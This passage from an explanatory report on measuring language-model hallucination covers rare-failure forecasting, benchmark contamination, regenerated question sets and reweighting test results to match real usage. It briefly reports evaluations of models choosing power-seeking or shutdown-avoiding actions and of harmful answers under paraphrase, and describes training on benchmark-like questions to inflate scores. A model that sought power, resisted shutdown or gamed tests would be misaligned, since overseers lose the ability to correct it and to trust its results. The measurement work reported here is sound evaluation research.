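where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). Q(n) is the failure probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds, and it serves as the forecast for the worst of n queries.

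Suppose one test query in 100 has a failure probability p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. The method assumes that it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, n. The forecast is 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries, 13% for the worst of 100,000 and 26% for the worst of a million. A developer who saw nothing worse than 1% in testing would therefore expect some users to encounter much higher risks.

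The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that these scores follow the Gumbel type. The fit depends on only ten queries, so a different test sample can change the forecast considerably.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested whether the model gave dangerous information about chemical or biological substances, and whether it chose misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice scenarios. They did not test hallucination.

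For dangerous information, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was still a factor of about 22, compared with about 210 for a simpler statistical method. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was less than 2 percentage points, compared with 5 points for misaligned actions.

These results support forecasts for up to 900 times as many queries as in the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

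The forecasts also assume that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. This was true by design in the experiments, because the researchers drew both sets from one pool of queries written by a language model. A developer could come close by sampling recent traffic. Applying the method to SimpleQA would forecast the worst question in a larger SimpleQA, not the worst prompt from ChatGPT's users.

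Angell and colleagues extended this work to include hallucination. They altered a model's internal activity to make it more likely to misbehave, then weighted each bad answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. A bad answer that the original model was 1,000 times less likely to give counted as a thousandth of a failure. This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to estimate the rates of rare behaviours.

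For hallucination, however, they used only 20 leading prompts and two small models. They chose leading prompts because they thought a typical harmless prompt had a negligible chance of causing a hallucination, but they didn't measure that chance. OpenAI found major errors in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses to ChatGPT-like prompts. That average is far from negligible, though most of the errors could come from a small share of the prompts.

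Forecasting the single worst prompt isn't very useful for hallucination, because finding a prompt that nearly always fails doesn't require a million queries. DeepSeek-V3, for example, got Kalai's birthday wrong on all three attempts. The share of prompts with a failure probability above, say, 50% would be more informative. Jones and colleagues forecast such shares for dangerous information, and their forecasts were off by a factor of six to seven on average.

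Angell and colleagues give a formula for the chance that at least one of n prompts has a failure probability above τ. The chance is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, where F(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most τ. If one prompt in 100,000 fails more than half the time, a service that receives 100,000 prompts has a 63% chance of getting at least one such prompt, and a service that receives a million is almost certain to get one.

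### Rare errors that repeat

An elicited rate overstates how often users encounter errors, because users don't search for the wording most likely to confuse a model. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that tests often induce hallucinations with unusual prompts, very long inputs or assigned personas, which don't reflect typical use. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to ever occur in practice. It can also miss common failures if it doesn't cover the prompts that cause them, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show that a model is safe.

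But a low typical-user rate can hide serious errors too. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 asks for a child's dose of a particular medicine, and the model always gives ten times the right dose. This adds only 0.001 percentage points to the typical-user rate. If the service receives 100 million prompts a day, 1,000 people a day get a dangerous answer. A random sample of 5,000 prompts has only a 5% chance of including any of these questions, whereas a search through questions about medicines might find the error quickly.

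It also matters whether the same prompt fails every time. Suppose model G has a 1% chance of hallucinating on every prompt, while model H always hallucinates on 1% of prompts and never on the others. Both have a typical-user rate of 1%. Someone who asks G the same question three times and takes the majority answer reduces the risk to about 0.03%. With H the risk stays at 1%, and the three matching answers may make the user more confident in the mistake.

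Asking a different model doesn't always avoid a hallucination. In the tests by Dasu and colleagues, 11 of the 270 impossible coding requests made all 17 models hallucinate.

When a search finds a failure, the evaluator can measure how serious it is by asking the same question repeatedly, trying randomly chosen rewordings and counting similar prompts in real traffic. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to make the target models fail, and found that the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen, it rose from 0.02% with the original wording to 45% with the worst paraphrase. If factual questions are as sensitive to wording, an evaluator who tests only one version could mistake a common failure for a rare one, or the reverse.

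## HalluLens and FreshQA: question sets that are regenerated

Some evaluators try to limit contamination, in which test questions end up in training data, by writing new questions for each run or by keeping the questions and updating the answers. But new questions also change the prompt distribution, so the measured hallucination rate can change even if the model doesn't.

### How contamination lowers the rate

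Suppose a model hallucinates on 40% of questions about minor artists, and a test contains 1,000 such questions. If 300 of them were in the training data and the model has memorised the answers, it hallucinates only on 40% of the other 700, so its measured rate is 28%. Users who ask about other minor artists will still see a rate of 40%. In general, if a share c of the questions has leaked and the model answers all of those correctly, a true rate of r is measured as (1 − c) · r.

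*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives direct evidence of leaks. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which appeared in the prompt. The table shows the share of questions that leaked in four knowledge tests.

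| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| GPQA-Main (science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| OpenBookQA (science and common knowledge) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |

The high figures are strong evidence that Baidu's ERNIE model trained on these tests. The low ones don't rule out contamination, because a model can memorise an answer without reproducing the question word for word.

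It's harder to tell how much the leaks helped. The researchers recalculated each model's score with every leaked question marked wrong, and ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, taking it from first to last among the four models. On OpenBookQA, its score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%. But only 14.6% of the questions in that test hadn't leaked, so ERNIE answered about 97% of those correctly, almost the same share as on the leaked ones. Either it would have answered most of the leaked questions correctly anyway, or it had also memorised questions that it didn't recite. The recalculated score is therefore a lower limit on how well the model would have done without the leaks, not an estimate.

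The study didn't include TruthfulQA or SimpleQA. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that TruthfulQA is contaminated, and *HalluLens* attributes the benchmark's saturation to training data that included the test. TruthfulQA also has faults that raise the measured hallucination rate. *HalluLens* examined Llama 3.1 405B's results on a multiple-choice version and found that over 200 answers marked wrong, about a quarter of the test, could have been correct.

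### New questions from Wikipedia

*HalluLens* tries to avoid leaks by generating its questions about Wikipedia for each run. PreciseWikiQA, its test of short answers, assumes that a model has read Wikipedia in training but hasn't seen the questions. A program creates 5,000 questions as follows:

1. Sort 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages from September 2023 into ten levels of difficulty. The measure is harmonic centrality, which is higher for pages that are fewer links away from the rest of Wikipedia.
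2. Choose 500 pages at random from each level, and one section from each page.
3. Have Llama 3.1 70B write a question about the section.
4. In a separate step, have the model answer the question from the section alone. If it can't, it writes a new question. The program also discards questions whose answers are longer than ten words.

People checked 250 of the reference answers and found 97.2% of them correct.

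*HalluLens* calculates the hallucination rate over the questions a model attempts. The rate was 45% for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama 3.1 405B, which refused over half of the questions. Over all questions, including refusals, the rates are about 43% and 12%. GPT-4o hallucinated more on the hardest pages, while Llama's rate hardly varied with difficulty. Users probably ask more about well-known pages, so weighting the questions to match user traffic should lower GPT-4o's rate more than Llama's.

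LongWiki uses the same pages to test long answers. It has 250 prompts, 50 from each of the five easier levels. It leaves out the harder levels because models might decline too many prompts about obscure subjects. The program again checks that the source section contains an answer, and drops the prompt if a trial answer has fewer than four sentences. A grader checks each claim in the model's answers against passages from Wikipedia.

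The passages supported 71% of GPT-4o's claims, but not all of the remaining 29% were false. In a check of 500 claims, the grader's verdicts matched people's 76.8% of the time, and its search missed the relevant evidence for 15.4% of claims.

### How much the regenerated sets vary

*HalluLens* ran PreciseWikiQA three times to see whether new questions changed the results. Averaged over 13 models, the standard deviation between runs was 0.56 percentage points for the share of correct answers and 1.01 points for the hallucination rate. Randomly sampling 5,000 questions for each run would by itself produce standard deviations of about 0.58 and 0.86 points, so regenerating the questions added little variation beyond sampling. The hallucination rate varies more because models that often refuse give fewer answers to grade.

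This stability depends on keeping the same source pages, difficulty levels and question writer. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) reran *HalluLens* with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of Llama as both question writer and judge. Gemini may write questions about more obscure details or grade partly correct answers more strictly. A rate from that version isn't comparable with one from the original, though both are called PreciseWikiQA.

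Replacing the Wikipedia pages could have a similar effect. *HalluLens* suggests that developers use a version of Wikipedia that matches their model's training data. That is sensible for testing whether a model can recall facts from its training data, but two developers who follow the advice will test their models on different facts.

### FreshQA: the same questions with new answers

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, introduced FreshQA, which keeps its questions and updates the answers. Researchers and freelancers wrote 600 questions, of which 500 form the test. The test began with 125 questions of each of four types:

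- never-changing, such as which breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping
- slow-changing, such as how many models of car Tesla offers
- fast-changing, such as Brad Pitt's most recent film
- false-premise, such as the round in which Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he wasn't allowed to play

Vu and colleagues left out of FreshQA any questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, and gave each remaining question a date for its next review. The FreshLLMs page for FreshQA lists 35 versions between February 26 and October 28, 2024, about one a week. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, lists another from May 6, 2025. Anyone reporting a FreshQA score therefore needs to give the date of the version as well as the date of the test.

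Updating the answers protects only some of the questions from contamination. The answer about the Queen's dogs stays the same, so a model that memorised it in 2023 will still be right. A memorised answer about Brad Pitt's latest film helps only until he makes another one. After that it is wrong, so contamination can raise the measured hallucination rate.

A model's score can also get worse while the model stays the same. Suppose a closed-book model gets 30% of the fast-changing questions wrong in January and 80% in December, because many of the answers have changed. Fast-changing questions make up a quarter of the test, so the model's overall error rate rises by 12.5 percentage points. Under the definition in *HalluLens*, the extra errors are outdated answers, not hallucinations.

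Questions can also change type. Vu and colleagues give the example of asking how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse. This question has a false premise while he is unmarried but becomes an ordinary question if he marries again. Suppose a model hallucinates on 40% of false-premise questions and 10% of slow-changing ones. If 25 of the 500 questions change from false-premise to slow-changing and the model's rate for each type stays the same, its overall rate falls by 1.5 points.

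FreshQA also has two ways of grading. The relaxed one requires only that the main answer be correct, while the strict one allows no false or outdated details. In April 2023, models answering without search were correct on at most 46.4% of the questions by the relaxed standard and 32.0% by the strict one. Those models are now obsolete, and not all of their other responses were hallucinations. GPT-4, for example, declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions.

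### Questions from news and knowledge graphs

*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) generates questions from the last 24 hours of news. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads articles from outlets such as the BBC, Reuters and Bloomberg and writes multiple-choice questions about them. It then checks the questions and discards any that are ambiguous, leave out a necessary date or refer to "the article". A run usually produces about 2,000 questions. The set from March 22, 2025, had 2,350 and cost about $4.21 to make.

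Reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 200 questions to be clear, and all 100 of the reference answers they checked matched the article. But OKBench mostly asks about events after a model's training data end, whereas PreciseWikiQA asks about facts the model has probably seen. Without search, a model that guesses among OKBench's four options will be wrong 75% of the time. That error rate is a poor measure of how often the model would make a false statement in conversation, where it could say that it doesn't know.

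Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply on new knowledge, and that the gap between small and large models narrowed when the models could retrieve articles. OKBench is therefore better suited to testing whether a product finds and uses current information than to measuring hallucination when a model answers from memory.

Dammu, Naidu and Shah (2025), in *Dynamic-KGQA*, use a knowledge graph, which is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a character and the author who created him. They start with a short text, look up the people and things it mentions in the knowledge graph YAGO 4.5, and add everything directly linked to them. They then reduce the result to a small connected network that includes as many of the people and things mentioned in the text as possible.

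A language model writes questions and answers from this network and lists the links that support each answer. A program discards a question if any of those links isn't in the network, and other language models check the wording and the answer. To get new questions from the same network, Dammu and colleagues reorder the links in the prompt and change the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is.

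Keeping the network fixed prevents the subject from changing between runs, and Dammu and colleagues present this as a way to keep the question sets statistically consistent. Difficulty can still vary, because some questions require following more links than others. From a network about John McClane, the hero of the *Die Hard* films, a model might generate a question about who created him, which takes one link, or about which company made a video game he appears in, which takes two. An evaluator would have to keep the proportion of one-link and two-link questions the same in each run.

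### What recent question sets cover

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) describes a set of 400 questions based on news from November 17 and 18, 2025. Half ask for a fact from a particular article, and half are general questions on the same themes. The articles appeared months after the tested models' training data ended, as far as the researchers know, but they can't rule out that earlier texts anticipated some of the events, for example if a company announced a product launch months in advance. The questions will also stop being new to models once developers train on text from that November.

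Questions from a short period cover whatever happened to be in the news. A set of 344 questions on Hugging Face draws on articles from August 2026, and three of its first 19 questions are about a college quarterback's heart operation. A set from another week might have more questions about elections or film releases. If a model knows more about politics than about college football, its measured hallucination rate will depend on which week's news the questions cover.

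*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating questions from textbooks. Gemini 3.1 Pro works out a chain of reasoning from a chapter and writes a multiple-choice question about it, and Claude Opus 4.6 checks the question. Experts found wrong reference answers in 3% of a random sample of machine-learning questions and in none of the sampled finance questions.

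These questions test reasoning more than factual recall, but they show how difficulty can change between versions of a test. Islam and colleagues dropped their easy and medium questions because those did little to separate the models. If they regenerate the test with a stronger question writer, the new "hard" questions may be harder than the current ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which produced the questions, are also among the 12 models they tested, so those two may have had an advantage.

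### When two runs can be compared

Suppose a model's true hallucination rate is 20%, and an evaluator tests it on 500 randomly generated questions. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500) = 1.8 points, so 95% of such tests will give a rate within about 3.5 points of 20%.

If two runs use separate sets of 500 questions, both have this error, and the difference between them has a margin of error of about 5 points. A fall from 20% to 17% is too small to show that the model improved. Even if the model and the kind of question stayed the same, about a quarter of such pairs of runs would differ by 3 points or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 20% to 17%, the evaluator would need about 2,600 questions in each run.

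Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison much more precise for the same number of questions. Suppose model A gets 100 of the 500 wrong and model B gets 85 wrong, including 70 that both get wrong. The 3-point difference then comes from 30 questions that only A got wrong and 15 that only B got wrong. Its margin of error is about 2.6 points, so B is probably better on questions of this kind. An evaluator who generates a new set should therefore test the older models on it too.

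That isn't always possible, because companies withdraw old models. In that case, an evaluator can include anchor questions, a fixed, unpublished set that appears in every run. If a model's rate rises from 20% to 26% on the new questions but stays at 18% on the anchors, the new questions are probably harder. If both rates rise by a similar amount, the model or the grader has probably changed. The anchor set has to be large enough to detect such a change. With 100 anchors and a rate of 18%, the margin of error is about 7.5 points.

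The anchors are hard to keep secret, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company that runs it. Anchors can also become outdated. Those about settled facts suit PreciseWikiQA, but they can't show whether this week's news questions are harder than last week's.

The sampling plan should also stay fixed between runs: the source, question template, question writer and its settings, filters, and number of questions from each subject and difficulty level. Each OKBench set has a signature that records the question writer, its settings and the time of generation. Li and colleagues ask anyone who reports a score to give the signature and share the questions. Others can then repeat the test exactly, but questions generated on different days may still differ in difficulty.

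For news questions, evaluators should also draw the test from several days. Suppose a model's true rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points, because some days' news is harder. With 5,000 questions from one day, the margin of error for its long-run rate is about 4.1 points, and adding more questions from that day can't reduce it below 3.9. With 500 questions from each of ten days, the margin is about 1.7 points for the same amount of grading. Reporting each day's result along with the average would show readers how much the rate depends on the day.

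### New questions from old sources

A newly written question can still ask for something the model has already seen. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact test questions from the training data doesn't end contamination, because paraphrases, discussions and synthetic examples may still point to the answer. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* cites an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4's scores after training on reworded test questions that standard leak checks had not caught.

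*HalluLens* overstates its case in calling PreciseWikiQA "ungameable". The code is public, so a developer could generate millions of questions from the same 44,754 pages and train a model on them. Few would match the next run's questions exactly, but many would ask for the same facts. The model would then know more about those pages, and its hallucination rate on PreciseWikiQA would really fall, but this wouldn't show that it had become more reliable on anything else, such as local history or the details of a medical guideline.

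*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this kind of training "benchmaxxing" and gives an example from programming. When researchers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks, the share that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the changed tasks may be harder than the originals, so benchmaxxing may not explain the whole drop.

News articles contain old facts too. One OKBench question asks in which year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed (1957), and reviewers rejected another that asked when the boxer George Foreman was born. An evaluator could record when each fact first became public and report separate rates for facts from before and after the model's training cutoff. The later facts are much less likely to have leaked, but a model without search has had no chance to learn most of them, so its rate on those questions mainly reflects whether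 it abstains when it doesn't know.

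## Estimating what users meet from a test that does not resemble them

Most of the rates in the ten cases do not measure how likely a user is to encounter a hallucination. The table lists one test from each case and the claim its results can support.

| Test | Source of the prompts | Selection rule | Denominator | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT-like prompts | ChatGPT conversations | described as representative, details unpublished | claims or responses | roughly how often ChatGPT with search made errors at the time |
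| SimpleQA | annotators | at least one of four model answers was wrong | all questions, or those attempted | which models recall hard facts best |
| Oumi's test of AI Overviews | SimpleQA | Google showed an overview with traceable citations | overviews | how accuracy on these questions changed between two dates |
| PopQA | Wikidata facts in templates | sampled facts of 16 kinds | all questions | how accuracy varies with a subject's popularity |
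| CREPE | a Reddit forum | enough upvotes | questions | how often that forum's questions contain a false premise |
| NonExistentRefusal | recombined and invented names | no match in a database or web search | prompts | how readily a model describes things that don't exist |
| FactBench | a public chat log | checkable prompts that models had answered badly | checkable claims | how models compare on difficult prompts from users |
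| Deployment simulation | recent ChatGPT conversations | random, with some users and products excluded | replies | how often OpenAI's grader will mark replies after release |
| SECA | reworded exam questions | the most damaging rewording found | questions | whether a rewording can cause an error, not how often users write one |
| PreciseWikiQA | Wikipedia pages | random pages at ten levels of difficulty | questions attempted | how often a model is wrong when it answers from memory about Wikipedia facts |

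A developer can avoid most conversions from test rates to user rates by resampling its own traffic, as OpenAI did in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Everyone else has to estimate the hallucination rate for typical users from prompts that differ from the ones users send.

### Reweighting by kind of prompt

The simplest way to estimate the error rate users meet is to weight a model's error rate on each kind of prompt by how often users send that kind, which requires data on what people ask. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had a language model classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. About 77% of messages fell under three topics: seeking information, practical guidance and writing. Asking for marathon qualifying times counts as seeking information because the answer is the same for everyone, while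 asking for a training plan for a particular runner counts as practical guidance.

Suppose an evaluator tests a chatbot on 700 requests for information and 100 prompts of each other kind. The hallucination rates in the next table are invented, but the weights to the right of the test's weights come from published usage data. The weights for work messages come from OpenAI's Signals, a regularly updated set of usage statistics, as reported in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026). Ma and colleagues also classified 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, the public log of a free chatbot.

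| Kind of prompt | Model's rate | Test | ChatGPT, July 2024 | ChatGPT, July 2025 | ChatGPT, work only | WildChat, Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seeking information | 12% | 70% | 14% | 24% | 11% | 20% |
| practical guidance | 5% | 10% | 29% | 29% | 25% | 15% |
| writing | 2% | 10% | 36% | 24% | 40% | 33% |
| everything else | 3% | 10% | 21% | 23% | 24% | 32% |
| **overall rate** | | **9.4%** | **4.5%** | **5.5%** | **4.1%** | **4.8%** |

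With the July 2025 weights, the calculation is 0.24 × 12% + 0.29 × 5% + 0.24 × 2% + 0.23 × 3% = 5.5%. This is well below the test's 9.4% because the test contains so many requests for information. The same model would have had a rate of 4.5% a year earlier. The rate rose because users started to ask for information more often and for writing less often, but the model would seem to have become worse if a developer published only the two overall rates.

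*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 existing benchmarks and changed their mix of questions by removing some from over-represented subjects. Overall scores shifted substantially on the benchmarks where models did much better on some subjects than on others, and stayed comparatively stable on the rest.

An evaluator can also choose weights to reproduce a known result. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, reweighted the questions in six benchmarks so that the scores ranked models in the order people preferred them. The new weights also worked for models that weren't used to set them. But because these weights are chosen to match a ranking, the weighted average doesn't estimate how often users see errors.

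### How far to trust the weights

Moving a share d of the total weight from one kind of prompt to another changes the overall rate by d times the difference between their error rates. Uncertainty about the weights therefore matters only when the error rates differ.

Random sampling adds little to the uncertainty. OpenAI bases Signals on 100,000 messages a month, according to its *Data Dictionary*, so a share of 24% has a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point. For a region with only 1,000 of those messages, the margin is about 2.6 points.

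Classification is a bigger problem. Chatterji and colleagues compared their topic classifier with human annotators on 149 WildChat messages, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The classifier scored 0.56 against the annotators' most common label, while pairs of annotators averaged 0.47. Most confusion was between seeking information and practical guidance, and the classifier labelled fewer messages as seeking information than people did. If 5% of all messages were labelled as guidance but belong under information, the chatbot's rate in the example rises by 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 percentage points, to about 5.9%.

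The evaluator should also classify the test prompts with the same definitions as the usage data. In its June report on the use of its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by what Claude produced. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). An explanation could be an answer to a factual question or part of a maths lesson, so the evaluator can't use the 17% in the table as the share of requests for information.

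Another difference is that OpenAI publishes shares of messages, while Anthropic and Ma and colleagues count conversations. In the Australian data, tutoring conversations averaged 3.13 turns and translation conversations 1.35. If there were equal numbers of tutoring and translation conversations, there would be about 2.3 times as many messages about tutoring as about translation.

Usage also differs between products. Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the study by Chatterji and colleagues, but The Decoder reports that coding made up 35% of Claude use in February 2026. The dates and definitions differ, but a gap this large can change the estimated overall rate. If a model made a false claim in 8% of its answers to coding requests, those answers would add 0.3 percentage points to its overall rate if coding made up 4.2% of use, and 2.8 points if it made up 35%.

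Even within one product, the mix of requests changes over days and months. Anthropic found that personal use rose from about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The Decoder reported that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% to 19% of its traffic in the three months to February.

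Public logs can change more abruptly. In the Australian WildChat data, self-expression (which includes greetings and personal reflection) was generally below 10% of conversations in 2023 and most of 2024 but reached 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues suggest that people were broadening their use of ChatGPT, but a change in who used the free service could have had the same effect. The 4.8% in the table is an average over the whole period and may not describe any single month.

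Even OpenAI's own data leave some users out. Chatterji and colleagues excluded business accounts, logged-out users, users who said they were under 18, and those who had opted out of having their messages used for training. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, and OpenAI warns that the dataset probably under-represents business and technical use. A sample of a law firm's own prompts would give better weights for estimating that firm's rate.

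### When the prompts differ within a category

Correct weights don't make the estimate accurate if the test's prompts are unusually hard for their category. Suppose the evaluator in the example tested requests for information with SimpleQA, whose questions are harder than typical requests of that kind, and measured an error rate of 40% instead of 12%. With the July 2025 weights, the overall rate would be 12.2%, more than twice the earlier estimate.

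Narrower categories, such as separate ones for questions about popular and obscure subjects, reduce this problem but leave fewer prompts in each category. If an evaluator divides 1,000 prompts evenly among the 24 categories that Chatterji and colleagues used, each category has about 42 prompts, and an error rate of 5% has a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points. These sampling errors partly average out in the overall rate, but a category that is common in real use and has few test prompts can still distort it.

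### Weighting individual prompts

Importance weighting applies the same idea to single prompts. If P(x) is the probability of a prompt x in real use and Q(x) its probability in the test, each answer gets the weight

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

and the estimated rate is

R̂ = Σᵢ wᵢ · yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if the answer to prompt i contains a hallucination and 0 if it doesn't. A prompt that is three times as common in traffic as in the test counts three times. Reweighting by category is a special case in which every prompt of one kind has the same weight. In the earlier example, requests for information have a weight of 0.24/0.70 = 0.34 and requests for guidance 0.29/0.10 = 2.9.

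Nobody knows the exact probability of an individual prompt, but an evaluator with a sample of traffic can estimate the ratio. The evaluator can mix equal numbers of traffic and test prompts and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a test prompt a probability c of coming from traffic, that prompt's weight is c/(1 − c). A prompt with a probability of 90% gets a weight of 9, and one with 20% gets 0.25.

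Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

which is roughly the number of equally weighted prompts that would give the same precision. For the 1,000 prompts in the example, it is about 490. This rule of thumb is somewhat pessimistic here, because it ignores the differences in error rate between the four kinds. A direct calculation gives a margin of error of 1.7 points for the 5.5% rate, compared with 1.4 points for 1,000 prompts drawn at random from traffic.

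A few very large weights harm the estimate far more. If 999 prompts have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 500, the effective sample size is about 9. That prompt has a third of the total weight, so the estimate depends largely on whether the model answered it correctly.

### Prompts that the test leaves out

If users send prompts that can't appear in the test, Q(x) is zero for those prompts and reweighting can't make up for their absence. In *From asking to doing* (2026), OpenAI reports that 7.8% of ChatGPT messages involve making, analysing or finding media such as images. Suppose a text-only test, correctly reweighted, gives a rate of 5% for the other 92.2%. The overall rate could be from 4.6%, if the model never hallucinates on media prompts, to 12.4%, if it always does. To narrow that range, the evaluator has to test some media prompts or assume that they resemble other prompts.

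Language is a larger gap. More than half of active ChatGPT users mainly write in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). If half of all prompts aren't in English, a 5% hallucination rate on an English-only test is compatible with an overall rate between 2.5% and 52.5%. The extremes, where the model hallucinates on none or all of the non-English prompts, are implausible, but the test can't rule them out. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, warns that English-first evaluation will miss the typical conversation in these countries.

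### Questions selected because a model failed them

Reweighting by subject also fails when an evaluator has kept only the questions a model answered incorrectly. If the model gives the same answers again, its hallucination rate is 100% in every subject, so any weighted average is also 100%.

An evaluator who wants to use known failures can avoid this by also keeping a random share of the questions the model passed. Suppose an old model fails on 500 of 10,000 random user prompts. The evaluator keeps all 500, plus 475 chosen at random from the other 9,500. Each of the 475 represents 20 prompts, so it gets a weight of 20, while each known failure gets a weight of 1.

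| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| wrong on the 500 known failures | 500 | 200 |
| wrong on the 475 others | 0 | 10 |
| rate without weights | 51% | 22% |
| rate with weights | 5% | 4% |

The new model seems to make fewer than half as many errors as the old one without the weights, but only a fifth fewer with them, because the ten new errors in the second group represent about 200 in traffic. Even that improvement is uncertain, since the 4% has a margin of error of more than one percentage point. OpenAI's results on flagged prompts have no such second group, so readers can't make this correction.

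### Sampling more of the risky prompts

The same method makes it easier to measure rare but dangerous errors. Suppose 1% of prompts ask about medicine doses, and 10% of those answers contain a dangerous mistake. A random sample of 2,000 prompts would yield, on average, 20 dose questions and two dangerous answers, which is too few to learn much about either.

If the evaluator instead grades answers to 1,000 dose questions and 1,000 other prompts, about 100 of the dose answers will be dangerous, an error rate of 10% with a margin of error of 1.9 points. Dose questions make up 1% of traffic, so they add 0.1 points to the overall rate of dangerous errors, with a margin of only 0.02 points. Finding 1,000 dose questions takes about 100,000 random prompts, but a program can search through those, and people have to check only the answers in the sample.

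For the overall rate of dangerous errors, however, the gain is limited by what the evaluator knows about the other 99% of prompts. Even if none of the 1,000 answers to those prompts is dangerous, the true rate for such prompts could be as high as 0.3%, three times the contribution from dose questions. Oversampling is most useful if earlier evidence or a large automatic check shows that dangerous errors are rare elsewhere.

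### Zero errors and grouped questions

The 0.3% comes from the "rule of three". If a model has a chance p of an error on each prompt, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. An evaluator who sees no errors in 300 prompts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.01% with the same confidence, the evaluator would need about 30,000 prompts without an error.

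The prompts have to be independent, but often they aren't. A test may include ten questions about each Wikipedia page, or an evaluator may sample several answers to one question. A model that has learned little about a page's subject is likely to get many of that page's questions wrong, so ten questions about one page provide less information than ten about different pages.

For groups of m questions, with a correlation ρ between the results within a group, the usual standard error has to be multiplied by

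√(1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, ten on each of 100 pages, and a model gets 20% wrong. Treating the questions as independent gives a margin of error of 2.5 points. If errors on the same page have a correlation of 0.3, the margin grows by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9, to 4.8 points. The test is then only as informative as about 270 independent questions.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* explains how to calculate these clustered standard errors from a test's results. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for doing so, cites that paper for the finding that they can be more than three times as large as the standard errors evaluators usually report. With groups of ten questions, a factor of three would require a correlation of about 0.9, meaning that nearly all questions in a group succeed or fail together. Larger groups can reach the same factor with a much weaker correlation.

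Claims in the same answer and prompts from the same user also form groups. An evaluator who checks 27 claims in each of 100 biographies has 2,700 claims but only 100 independent answers, so the margin of error for a claim-level rate should account for this grouping.

Another option is to estimate each question's difficulty along with each model's accuracy. NIST tried this with 22 models and three benchmarks. The method correctly estimated accuracy on the wider population of similar questions and quantified the uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

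### Correcting for an imperfect grader

A grader's mistakes shift the rate itself, so a larger test doesn't remove them. If a grader catches a share s of real hallucinations and wrongly marks a share f of sound answers, the true rate is

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

where m is the measured rate. With a measured rate of 6%, a grader that catches 85% of hallucinations and wrongly marks 3% of sound answers implies a true rate of (6 − 3)/(85 − 3) = 3.7%.

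This correction is sensitive to f. If the evaluator estimated the 3% from 500 sound answers, that estimate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, and the true rate could be anywhere from 1.9% to 5.4%, before allowing for uncertainty in s and m. The formula uses separate rates for the grader's two kinds of mistakes, so a single figure for how often the grader agrees with people isn't enough.

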